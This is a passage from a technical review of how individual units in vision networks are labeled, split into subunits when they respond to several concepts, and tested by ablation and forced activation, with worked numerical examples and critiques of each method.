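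Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested more directly which units the network uses. They set the output of one conv5 unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's score for the correct class fell. For the average class, only 9 of the 256 units had a clearly larger effect than the rest. Setting those 9 to zero together lowered the average score from 69.2 by 48.6 points, compared with 28.8 points for setting all the others to zero.

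By this measure, the network depends on far fewer units for a class than the 40 or so that Agrawal and colleagues needed for 90 percent of the full score. The two numbers measure different things and come from differently trained networks, but they show why the size of a good combination isn't a reliable count of the units the network relies on. The other 247 units still matter as a group, though hardly any has a noticeable effect alone.

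According to human annotators, about 40 percent of the influential units responded to a recognizable part of the object, compared with 7 percent of all units. At least for naming objects, then, the units the network depends on most are much more likely to have a clear meaning.

### Is one vector per concept enough?

Net2Vec gives each concept a single vector, which assumes that the same weights suit every example. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) test this assumption by fitting a separate vector for each image. The vector for a photograph of a car contains the weights that best separate the car from the rest of that photograph. If the network encoded all cars the same way, their vectors should form one compact group.

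The six networks studied included convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. The vectors for "car" formed separate clusters for nearby, middle-distance and distant cars. Vectors for different concepts sometimes overlapped, as with cars, buses and trucks in DETR, an object detector. One DETR cluster mixed bicycles with motorcycles, and another mixed bears with capybaras, which were absent from the network's training data.

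Mikriukov and colleagues average the vectors in each cluster to produce one vector per variant of a concept. They report that these averaged vectors outline concepts slightly but consistently better than the vectors from methods that use only one per concept. The small difference suggests that a single vector is a reasonable approximation, even though it hides the variants.

Differences between the vectors for individual images are harder to interpret. A layer with 300 units and a 14 × 14 grid has more weights to fit than grid locations, so many different vectors might outline the same car equally well. The vectors also depend on the background. A vector that separates a cat from a sofa may differ from one that separates the same cat from a sofa and a dog. Mikriukov and colleagues consider this an advantage because it shows which surroundings affect the encoding. But it also means two cat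 vectors can differ even if the network encodes both cats identically.

The vectors were stable in most of the layers tested. Adding a small amount of noise to an image gave a new vector that had a correlation of 0.95 or more with the old one. The high IoUs, between 0.63 and 0.69 for the layers of one convolutional network, are less informative because each vector was scored on the same image it was fitted to. They can't be compared with Net2Vec's scores on new images.

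Mikriukov and colleagues used the same training formula as Net2Vec and point out that fitting with it can get stuck on weights that are not the best ones. In their tests, the choice of starting weights strongly affected how often the fit failed completely. The Net2Vec results may therefore underestimate how well a combination of units can outline a concept.

### More than a hundred "dog" units

A layer may have different units for different variants of "car", and all of these units could get the same label. Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred units related to dogs in the layer before the output of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their method, SemanticLens, takes the images that activate a unit most, crops them to the relevant region, and uses a model trained on pictures and text to turn each crop into a list of numbers. It averages these lists and gives the unit the label whose text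 matches the average most closely. If no label matches better than an empty text, the unit stays unlabeled.

The hundred "dog" units may not all represent one concept, because ImageNet has more than a hundred categories for dog breeds and this network has to tell them apart. Dreyer and colleagues found that it had learned more specific concepts, such as the fur textures of particular dogs, than a less extensively trained ResNet-50. The less trained network used one mop-like concept to recognize both mops and the Komondor, a breed with a coat of long white cords, while the better-trained one had a separate concept for the breed.

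Many of the "dog" units may therefore represent narrower concepts that the label list didn't include. A unit that responds only to Komondors could represent that breed completely and still be one of a hundred units labeled "dog". The same layer might appear to have an almost local encoding if the list included breeds instead of just "dog".

The count also can't show how many units are needed to recognize dogs, because it uses only each unit's strongest activations. In the much smaller conv5 layer of AlexNet, Agrawal and colleagues needed 2 units to reach half the full score for dogs and 30 to reach 90 percent. A similar test on the ResNet-50 could show whether its "dog" units mostly duplicate each other or respond to different dogs.

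## Units that respond to several unrelated concepts

Although more than a hundred units may share the label "dog", a single unit may also respond to things that no one label covers. Mu and Andreas judged 31 percent of the units they inspected to be polysemantic, and some of Fong and Vedaldi's filters were each the best match for 20 or more concepts. But even when a unit responds to a mixed set of images, the things it responds to may still be related.

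### Unrelated or only unnamed

Suppose a unit's strongest activations fall on dogs and cats. It may respond to pets in general, a concept missing from the list of labels, or to a visual feature that dogs and cats share, such as fur. Or it may respond to each for a different reason, as it might to two things with nothing in common. Network dissection could label the unit "dog" in all three cases, but researchers can distinguish them by testing the unit on new images.

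| What the unit responds to | New images that should activate it | Images that should not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pets | Goldfish, parrots | Wolves, bears |
| Fur | Bears, fur coats | Hairless cats |
| Dogs and cats separately | Hairless cats, unfamiliar dog breeds | Goldfish, fur coats |

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rule out the possibility that the unit detects a feature shared by the cats and cars, using feature visualization, which adjusts the pixels of an image to raise a unit's activation. The resulting images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

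This is good evidence that each of these things activates the unit. The furry legs count against the idea that the unit just detects pairs of bright round shapes, which could explain its response to both eyes and headlights. If that idea were right, owls should also activate the unit and a sleeping cat's face should not. It is less clear how many concepts the unit responds to, because cat faces and cat legs could both count as "cat".

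The unit that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues describe as responding to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws is more likely to be detecting a feature that all three share. If that feature is contact with the ground, the unit should also respond to table legs, but not to the wheels of an overturned car.

A unit that seems to respond to unrelated objects may be responding to a shared feature that has no everyday name. InceptionV1 has a family of units that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other, which helps find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. These units confused Olah and colleagues at first, and anyone who listed the objects in the images that activate them could easily have called them polysemantic. A researcher can test them with artificial images that contain only a fine pattern and a smooth area.

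### Does a layer have to share its units?

If a layer must represent more concepts than it has units, at least one unit must help to represent several. This counting argument is the usual reason to expect polysemantic units.

However, it is hard to tell whether a layer has too few units. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, and the network sorts images into 1,000 categories. Yet Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found units there that respond to unrelated categories, so a shortage of units relative to categories can't explain this. The network may need many more concepts than categories, but their number is unknown.

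A network also doesn't have to represent every concept in the same layer. In InceptionV1, units that detect curves feed into units in the next layer that detect circles and spirals. Later layers may not need to represent the curves separately, but the last layer must still preserve the distinctions the network needs for its answer.

The counting argument shows that some concepts must share units when a layer has too few to give each concept its own, but it doesn't show that unrelated concepts must share a unit. For example, a unit that responds only to stripes could help to represent zebras, tigers and deckchairs.

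### Superposition

The usual explanation for unrelated concepts sharing units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents along some direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies superposition in small networks trained on artificial data, for example with five features and two dimensions.

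Five directions in a plane can be spaced 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, reading the activations along a neighbouring direction gives a false signal of 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative values to zero removes the false signal and leaves 0.69 of the real one. But if the features on both sides of an absent feature are present with strength 1, its reading is 0.62, and the subtraction leaves a false signal of 0.31.

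Superposition works best when features rarely occur together, so training should favor combining unrelated things, such as clocks and cauliflowers, over things that often appear in the same picture.

Polysemantic units are not proof of superposition, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that units also become polysemantic when features lie along directions that are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the units. Two units can represent two features this way, each responding to both, even though the layer has room to give each feature its own unit. Rotating the layer could then separate the features completely. If the layer has more features than dimensions, no rotation can put all their directions at right angles to each other.

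### Splitting a unit between two categories

Hesse and colleagues identify polysemantic units by comparing the inputs that a unit receives from the preceding layer. They expect two dog breeds to activate a unit through similar inputs, and unrelated objects to activate it through different ones. Their procedure has three steps:

1. For each training image, they estimate how much every unit in the layer contributes to the score of the correct category. The estimate is the unit's activation multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with that activation. A unit is relevant to a category if it supplies more than 3 percent of the total contribution in more than 75 percent of the category's images.
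2. If a unit is relevant to two categories, they use the same method to estimate how much each unit in the preceding layer contributes to its activation. They average these contributions over each category's images, which gives one list of numbers per category.
3. They compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the inputs contribute in the same proportions. If it is below 0.5, they call the unit polysemantic.

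They chose the 0.5 threshold by hand after finding that nearly all the pairs of categories below it were far apart in WordNet. This check can't rule out that categories far apart in meaning still look alike. One of their examples, unit 1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. The similarity between these two categories is 0.47, just below the threshold.

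To split the unit, they replace it with three new ones. The clock copy drops the inputs that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the cauliflower copy drops those that matter mainly for clocks. The third unit keeps only the inputs that aren't specific to either category. Adding the two copies counts these shared inputs twice, so the network subtracts the third unit to recover the original activation.

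In an invented example, a unit has three inputs with weights 2, 3 and 1. The first input matters mainly for clocks, the second mainly for cauliflowers, and the third equally for both. Their activations are 4, 0 and 2 for a clock picture and 0, 3 and 2 for a cauliflower picture.

| | Clock picture | Cauliflower picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original unit | 10 | 11 |
| Clock copy | 10 | 2 |
| Cauliflower copy | 2 | 11 |
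| Shared inputs only | 2 | 2 |

For the clock picture, 10 + 2 − 2 gives the original 10.

Hesse and colleagues split every unit in the layer that met their definition and tested the copies on new images. The copies' activation averaged 114 and 125 percent of the original unit's on images of their own category, and −21 and −9 percent on images of the other category. The third unit's average was close to zero.

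The method partly guarantees these results. Removing the inputs that matter most for cauliflowers should make a copy respond less to cauliflowers, and the researchers set the cut-off for removal to separate the two categories as much as possible on the training images. Splitting a unit that responds to two similar dog breeds would be a useful control. If its copies separated the breeds just as well, the result for clocks and cauliflowers would be weak evidence of polysemanticity. The test also covers only two of the 1,000 categories, so the clock copy might still respond to something else.

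### Splitting a unit without labels

The method that Hesse and colleagues use needs category labels and separates only two categories at a time. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, had already found a way to avoid labels. They took the 100 images that activate a unit most and grouped them by the contributions of the preceding layer's units. This sorts the images but leaves the network unchanged. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, also group inputs without labels, but they then divide the unit itself into subunits:

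1. They run unlabeled images through the network and collect the positions where the unit is most active. In the main experiment, they kept 400,000 positions per unit, about a sixth of those sampled.
2. At each position, they multiply every input by its weight to get its exact contribution. They scale each list of contributions to length 1, so that only the proportions matter.
3. They group similar lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and determines how many there are. Each cluster becomes a subunit.
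4. They divide the original weights among the subunits. If an input contributes clearly more to one cluster than to the others, that subunit gets the whole weight. If the input stands out in several clusters, their subunits share the weight equally. If it doesn't stand out in any, all the subunits share it.
5. They add up the subunits' activations. Because the shares of each weight add up to the original weight, the sum equals the unit's original activation for every image.

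In the example with clocks and cauliflowers, each subunit would get half of the third input's weight. The clock subunit would have activations of 9 and 1 for the two pictures, and the cauliflower subunit would have 1 and 10. Adding the two activations for each picture gives 10 and 11, so there is no need to subtract a third unit.

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They compared it with sparse autoencoders, including one called Matching Pursuit, using two main scores, both given below as percentages. The coherence score is the average similarity among the 100 images that activate a unit most, measured in the network's representation. The prediction score is the correlation between the unit's real activations on new images and those predicted from a single concept.

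| Network | Units | Coherence | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | Original | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| DINOv2 | Random split | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| DINOv2 | Matching Pursuit | 56.9 | 31.8 |
| DINOv2 | DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | Original | 9.9 | 18.2 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | Matching Pursuit | 30.4 | 33.0 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | DUNE | 32.7 | 18.5 |

The random split divides each unit's weights among subunits without using the contributions. It scores low, so the improvement in DINOv2 doesn't come just from having about eight times as many units. DUNE left DINOv2's accuracy at 84.3 percent, while replacing the activations with Matching Pursuit's approximation lowered it to 82.9 percent.

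The results for ConvNeXt V2, the only convolutional network tested, are much weaker. DUNE raised the coherence score but hardly changed the prediction score. When three vision-language models ranked six options, including the original units, by how coherent their top images looked, DUNE came fourth.

The coherence score can also be misleading. In DINOv2, a method that clustered the activations directly got a coherence score of 80 but a prediction score of only 26. Bağcı and colleagues say the coherence score was high because this method builds its directions in the same representation that the score uses.

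### What a successful split shows

If a unit splits cleanly, different things activate it through largely separate groups of inputs. The whole unit may then be the wrong thing to label, because "clock" describes one group and "cauliflower" another. Separating the groups helps explain how the network computes the activation, but the next layer receives only their sum. An activation of 10 or 11 could come from a clock or a cauliflower, so the next layer needs other units to distinguish them.

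Separate inputs also don't prove that the concepts are unrelated. A unit for pets might detect dogs through some inputs and cats through others, and a unit for dogs' heads might combine inputs for left-facing and right-facing heads. Either method could split these units too. Comparing inputs therefore can't show whether a unit responds to several unrelated concepts or to one general concept missing from the list. Telling these apart requires testing the unit on new images, such as the goldfish.

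*PURE* has examples of both related and unrelated groups. One unit separated into lipsticks and boars, which have no obvious connection. Another separated into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, which could reasonably share the label "white spots". Dreyer and colleagues fixed the number of groups at two in these examples, so the algorithm would have divided even a unit with a single meaning.

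### Checks beyond the top images

Dreyer and colleagues evaluated their groups by using CLIP to measure how similar the top image patches were, and they acknowledge that the method still needs controlled tests or human feedback. Hesse and colleagues added feature visualization to their tests on new images. The visualization for the clock copy still showed faint cauliflower patterns, possibly because the two copies share inputs.

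The prediction score in *DUNE* is a broader check because it covers new images and weak activations. Bağcı and colleagues also tested whether changing subunits has specific effects in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures. To remove a cake from a description, for example, they asked the model whether the picture showed a cake and found the subunits that contributed most to the answer "yes". They then set those subunits to zero and had the model describe the picture.

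With one setting, changing the subunits removed the chosen object from 54 percent of the descriptions and preserved 67 percent of the other objects. Changing the original units removed the chosen object about as often, in 55 percent of cases, but preserved only 41 percent of the others. Changes to subunits were therefore more selective than changes to whole units.

This doesn't confirm the subunits' labels, because the researchers chose the subunits for their effect on the answer, not for what their top images showed. A subunit labeled "cake" might also respond to hats or drums. A more direct test would be to show each subunit new objects that look like the one it is labeled with, such as broccoli and popcorn for "cauliflower", but none of these studies reports such a test.

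## Whether the network uses a unit for the concept on its label

Bağcı and colleagues tested whether the model's output depended on certain subunits by switching them off to remove a cake from a description. An overlap score can't test this, because it leaves out the later layers and measures only a correlation between the unit and the concept.

Suppose a network has to tell bedrooms from kitchens, and one of its units matches lamps with an IoU of 0.30. The last layer computes two scores, and the network answers with the higher one:

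bedroom = 2 × bed unit + 1 × lamp unit

kitchen = 2 × stove unit + 1 × lamp unit

If the activations for a picture are 3 for the bed unit, 1 for the stove unit and 5 for the lamp unit, the scores are 11 and 7. Without the lamp unit, they are 6 and 2. The lamp unit has an excellent label and the highest activation of the three, but it adds the same amount to both scores, so it can never change which score is higher.

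Researchers intervene in a network to find out whether it uses a unit. In ablation, they set the unit's output to zero and look for changes in the network's output. In forced activation, they set the unit to a high value where the concept is absent and check whether the network's output changes as if the concept were present. Both interventions change only the units the researcher chooses, unlike pasting an object into a picture.

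### Removing units from a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues applied both interventions in their 2020 study. They first labeled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. For this version of network dissection, they used a segmentation model to draw the concept masks and kept the top 1 percent of each unit's activations. The units matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

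Bau and colleagues then set each unit to zero in turn, without retraining the network, and measured the accuracy for each scene category separately. They used balanced accuracy, so guessing scores 50 percent. For "ski resort", the four units whose removal lowered accuracy the most had responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They ranked the units on training images and used other images to measure the effect of removing whole sets of units.

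| Units removed | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results were similar for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a category lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0 percent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

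The drop in balanced accuracy understates how many ski resorts the network stopped recognizing. If the network rarely labels other scenes as ski resorts, a balanced accuracy of 81.4 percent means that it recognized about 63 of the 100 ski resorts in the test, and 53.5 percent means that it recognized about 7, a loss of about 56 correct answers. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, or about 250 of the 36,500 test images, so most of the lost answers were in other categories. The 20 units are very important for recognizing ski resorts, but the network also uses them for other scenes.

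The last row of the table is harder to interpret because a balanced accuracy of 77.7 percent could mean that the network recognized 55 percent of ski resorts with no false alarms, or that it recognized 90 percent of them but mislabeled a third of all other scenes as ski resorts. Many false alarms are plausible, since overall accuracy fell to 2.1 percent. The remaining 20 units may not be enough to pick out ski resorts in practice.

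Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detection in this layer is "not spurious", because each unit is important to particular scenes. The experiment shows that the network depends on these units, but it is weaker evidence that their labels are correct, because the network classifies scenes, not objects. A unit that responded to any large white area could be labeled "snow" and be important for recognizing ski resorts.

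They also found that units among the top four for many categories had higher IoUs than units important to one category or none. This may be because common objects such as trees and beds appear in many kinds of scene and have plenty of annotated pixels, which would raise both a unit's IoU and the number of categories it is important to.

In another experiment, they changed photographs in ways too small for people to see, causing the network to give a wrong answer. When its answer for a ski resort changed to "bedroom", activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas. Over 1,000 such images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original category and the false one. This is expected, since the changes were designed to alter the answer, but it confirms the ranking of the units without setting any of them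 to zero.

### Removing trees and adding doors

An image generator allows a more direct test, because researchers can look for the labeled concept in its output. Bau and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that resemble its training photographs. Its generator turns a list of random numbers into an image through a series of convolutional layers. A "tree" unit in the generator may help to draw trees, but it can't be detecting them, because it activates before the image exists.

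Researchers ranked the 512 units in one layer of a church-scene generator by their IoU with trees in the finished images. Switching off the top 20 units removed 53.3 percent of the tree pixels across 10,000 images. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them.

Bau and colleagues also set the 20 units with the highest IoU for doors to high values at chosen locations. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and their size and style suited the building. Doors almost never appeared in the sky or on a tree. In an earlier study, *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) traced the effect of such an intervention through the later layers. The effect grew until the twelfth layer, and by the last layer it was larger on buildings than near trees or sky. The door units therefore help draw a door, but whether one appears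 also depends on the activations around them.

*GAN Dissection* also describes a way to choose units by their effect instead of their overlap. For a set of units U and a concept c, the average causal effect is

effect(U, c) = average amount of c with U forced on − average amount of c with U forced off

There are too many possible sets of units to test, so the method gives each unit a strength between 0 and 1 and adjusts the strengths to make the effect large, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. Turning off the units chosen this way removed more of the trees than turning off the same number of units with the highest IoU. The units that best match a concept are therefore not always the ones that contribute most to producing it.

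The researchers used 20 units in all of these interventions so that they could compare concepts, not because a tree or a door needs 20. Almost half of the tree pixels survived the removal of 20 tree units, so other units must also be able to produce trees. Many units therefore contribute to one concept, which is evidence of a distributed encoding. The ski resort result is different. The scene depends on several units, but the four most important ones had four different labels, so each object in the scene could still have its own unit.

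Some objects were harder to remove. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were just as hard to remove from bedrooms. The 2018 study suggests that the generator has learned to treat some objects as optional and others as essential to the scene. Another explanation is that essential objects have more units. A generator of living rooms had 65 sofa units in one layer, so switching off 20 of them would leave more than two-thirds on.

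These effects depend on which 20 units are disturbed. In another test, people picked 20 units that produced visible defects. Removing them improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while removing 20 random units gave 43.17.

### Does a selective unit matter more?

Researchers who study labeled units usually assume that the units with the clearest responses are important to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a version of this assumption. They measured each unit's class selectivity:

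selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_other is its average for all other classes. A unit that activates equally for every class scores 0, and one that activates for a single class scores 1.

Researchers removed units one at a time and recorded the increase in the network's loss on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. In a convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the loss less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing others.

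Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading and that such units may even harm a network. But they measured selectivity for the network's output classes, and they caution that the result may not hold for concepts. A wheel unit that responds equally to cars, buses and bicycles would have low class selectivity even if it responded only to wheels.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy hides damage to individual classes. They removed a conv5 unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing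 the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Both results can be true because overall accuracy is the average over all the categories. Losses of 23 and 15 points, spread over 365 categories, lower the average by only 0.1 points. If removing one unit lowers accuracy by 20 points in a single category, and removing another lowers it by half a point in every category, the second unit is about nine times as important by average accuracy, but the first is 40 times as important by the worst damage to any one category. A highly selective unit can therefore be vital to its own category and still barely affect the average, and small gains in unrelated categories reduce its effect on the average further.

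For a unit labeled "bed", damage by class is the more relevant measure, but it can exaggerate a unit's importance because the worst of 365 results is likely to be bad by chance. Suppose that in a typical category, with 200 test images, removing a unit randomly changes 10 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The worst category would then lose about 7 points of accuracy even if the unit had no special role in it. Losses of 15 to 50 points are too large to explain this way. Chance would also produce gains as large as the losses, but the largest gains in any category were slight.

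As a control, Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed random directions, obtained by rotating the layer, and found that this damaged particular categories less than removing units did. When they removed the five most damaging units for a category, its accuracy fell by about 28 points on average, and when they removed ten, it fell by more than 40. Removing random units had a negligible effect.

They also tested whether a unit's overlap with concepts can predict which scene category is most damaged by removing the unit. They trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets, using each unit's IoU with all of Broden's concepts, and tested it on units from two others. It picked the correct category out of 365 for 38.7 percent of the units. This is much stronger evidence than the ski resort example that what a unit responds to is related to what the network uses it for, because nobody picked the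 units after seeing their labels. However, the classifier used all of a unit's scores, so the result doesn't show how well the single best label would predict the category.

Part of the disagreement may come from comparing units in different layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed growing sets of units from fully connected networks. When they ranked the units of all layers together, selectivity was a poor guide to importance, as Morcos and colleagues had found. Within a single layer, the more selective units were generally more important. Both can happen if units in early layers are less selective but removing them does more damage. Differences between layers don't fully explain what Morcos and colleagues found, because they also checked each layer separately and saw no relationship between selectivity and importance.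 Amjad and colleagues argue that researchers learn little from removing units one at a time, because other units often carry the same information.

In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) measured how independent a unit's responses are from those of the other units in its layer. They report that interpretable units are highly independent but not critical to the network's performance on new images. This agrees with the other studies on overall performance.

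### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can show what happens when a trained network loses a selective unit, but not whether the network had to develop such units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) addressed this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalizes the average selectivity of all units outside the output layer.

The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs.

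| Penalty on selectivity | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| Moderate | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| Strong | 0.12 | about the same as with no penalty |

Reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 in a ResNet-20 trained on ten classes lowered accuracy by roughly 2 points. Even the smallest selectivity reward tested lowered accuracy, and a strong reward reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to about 25 percent.

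A network could avoid the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combinations with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so the network had not simply moved its selectivity into combinations. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where object labels are most common, so the networks may have only moved their selectivity there rather than reduced it.

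The experiment shows that an accurate classifier can do without much class selectivity in single units. An ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, because a network trained under a penalty may solve the task differently. The units in the ordinary ResNet-18 also weren't very selective. A unit with a selectivity of 0.35 activates only about twice as strongly for its best class as for the others, so it is far from responding only to dogs, for example. Like the 2018 study, this one measured selectivity for classes, not concepts.

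### Causal tests from 2026

Recent interventions in vision models mostly involve groups of units. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranks the channels of a convolutional network by how strongly they are linked to the tail of a Birman cat in one photograph. With 70 percent of the channels removed, the average probability of "Birman" on other photographs was 0.61 if the channels most linked to the tail were removed first, 0.88 if they were removed last, and 0.83 if the order was random. The random order is a good control, and the comparison shows that the ranking identifies channels that matter for Birmans. But the network still favoured the right answer after losing most of its tail channels, so it must be able to recognize the breed in other ways.

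*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tests groups of units that respond to faces in a model whose selective units form clusters. Suppressing the most face-selective units impaired face recognition, while suppressing units for bodies, scenes or objects barely affected it. When the researchers drove 15 percent of the face units towards "face", the model's output indicated faces for nearly every picture. Driving the units for the other categories had much weaker effects. The face results support the group's label and the claim that the model uses the group, but they don't support either for any single unit.

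A strong response to a class can also be a poor indicator of what the network uses to recognize it. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) finds, for each class, the pattern of activations most correlated with it. Removing these patterns from the deeper half of a vision transformer impaired other classes more than the chosen one. Removing patterns selected by their contribution to the output was better at impairing the chosen class.

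*LINE* tests whether the labeled object causes the unit to activate. An image model erases the object from a photograph and leaves the rest of the scene alone, and the unit's activation falls. This is better evidence of causation than overlap, but the test doesn't measure the unit's effect on the network's answer.

### What ablation can't show

A network may use a unit even if removing that unit has no effect. Suppose a network answers "bedroom" whenever the total activation of two bed units exceeds 5, and each has an activation of 6 when a bed is present. Removing either unit leaves a total of 6, so the answer stays the same and both units seem useless. Removing both makes the network miss every bedroom. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that mattered for most classes, others that mattered for a few, and some that didn't seem to matter. According to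 Amjad and colleagues, the same study found that removing two units together often did more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

Later parts of a network can also make up for a missing unit. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes that because of this self-repair, the measured importance of a component partly reflects how well the rest of the network compensates. The effect of removing a component may therefore understate how much it did in the intact network.

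The opposite error is also possible, because an intervention can put the network in a state that real images never produce. Suppose a unit's activation is about 4 on every image and slightly higher on beds. Setting it to zero would shift the input to the next layer on all images, and the damage would have little to do with beds. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that setting components to zero can cause such disruptions.

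Replacing the unit's output with its average would avoid the shift in this example, but Morcos and colleagues found that this harmed their convolutional networks more than setting the output to zero. This may be because many units output zero on most images, so a constant positive value is more unusual for them. Even when zero is a normal output for each unit, it may be unusual in combination with the outputs of other units. In a photograph of a ski slope, the units for mountains and trees would normally be active together with the snow unit, and the later layers have never processed a snowy slope with the snow unit at zero.

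Forced activation has the same problem. The generator would probably never set twenty door units to high values in the middle of the sky by itself. A door may fail to appear there because the generator has learned something about where doors belong, or only because the later layers handle such an unusual input poorly. Conversely, an intervention can change a model's behavior through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

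Good controls can rule out some of these errors. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), which is about attention heads rather than convolutional units, recommends comparing each removal with matched controls, on data that the researchers didn't use to choose the component. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that removing convolutional units with large weights does more damage, whatever the units respond to, so random units are a weak control. A better control for the bed unit would be a unit with similar weights and activations but a different label.

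None of the classifier experiments shows whether the network needs the bed unit for bedrooms because it uses the unit to recognize beds. A researcher could test this by dividing the photographs of youth hostels into those that show a bed and those that don't, and then removing the unit. If the network uses it to recognize beds, nearly all of the 23-point loss should come from the photographs with beds.
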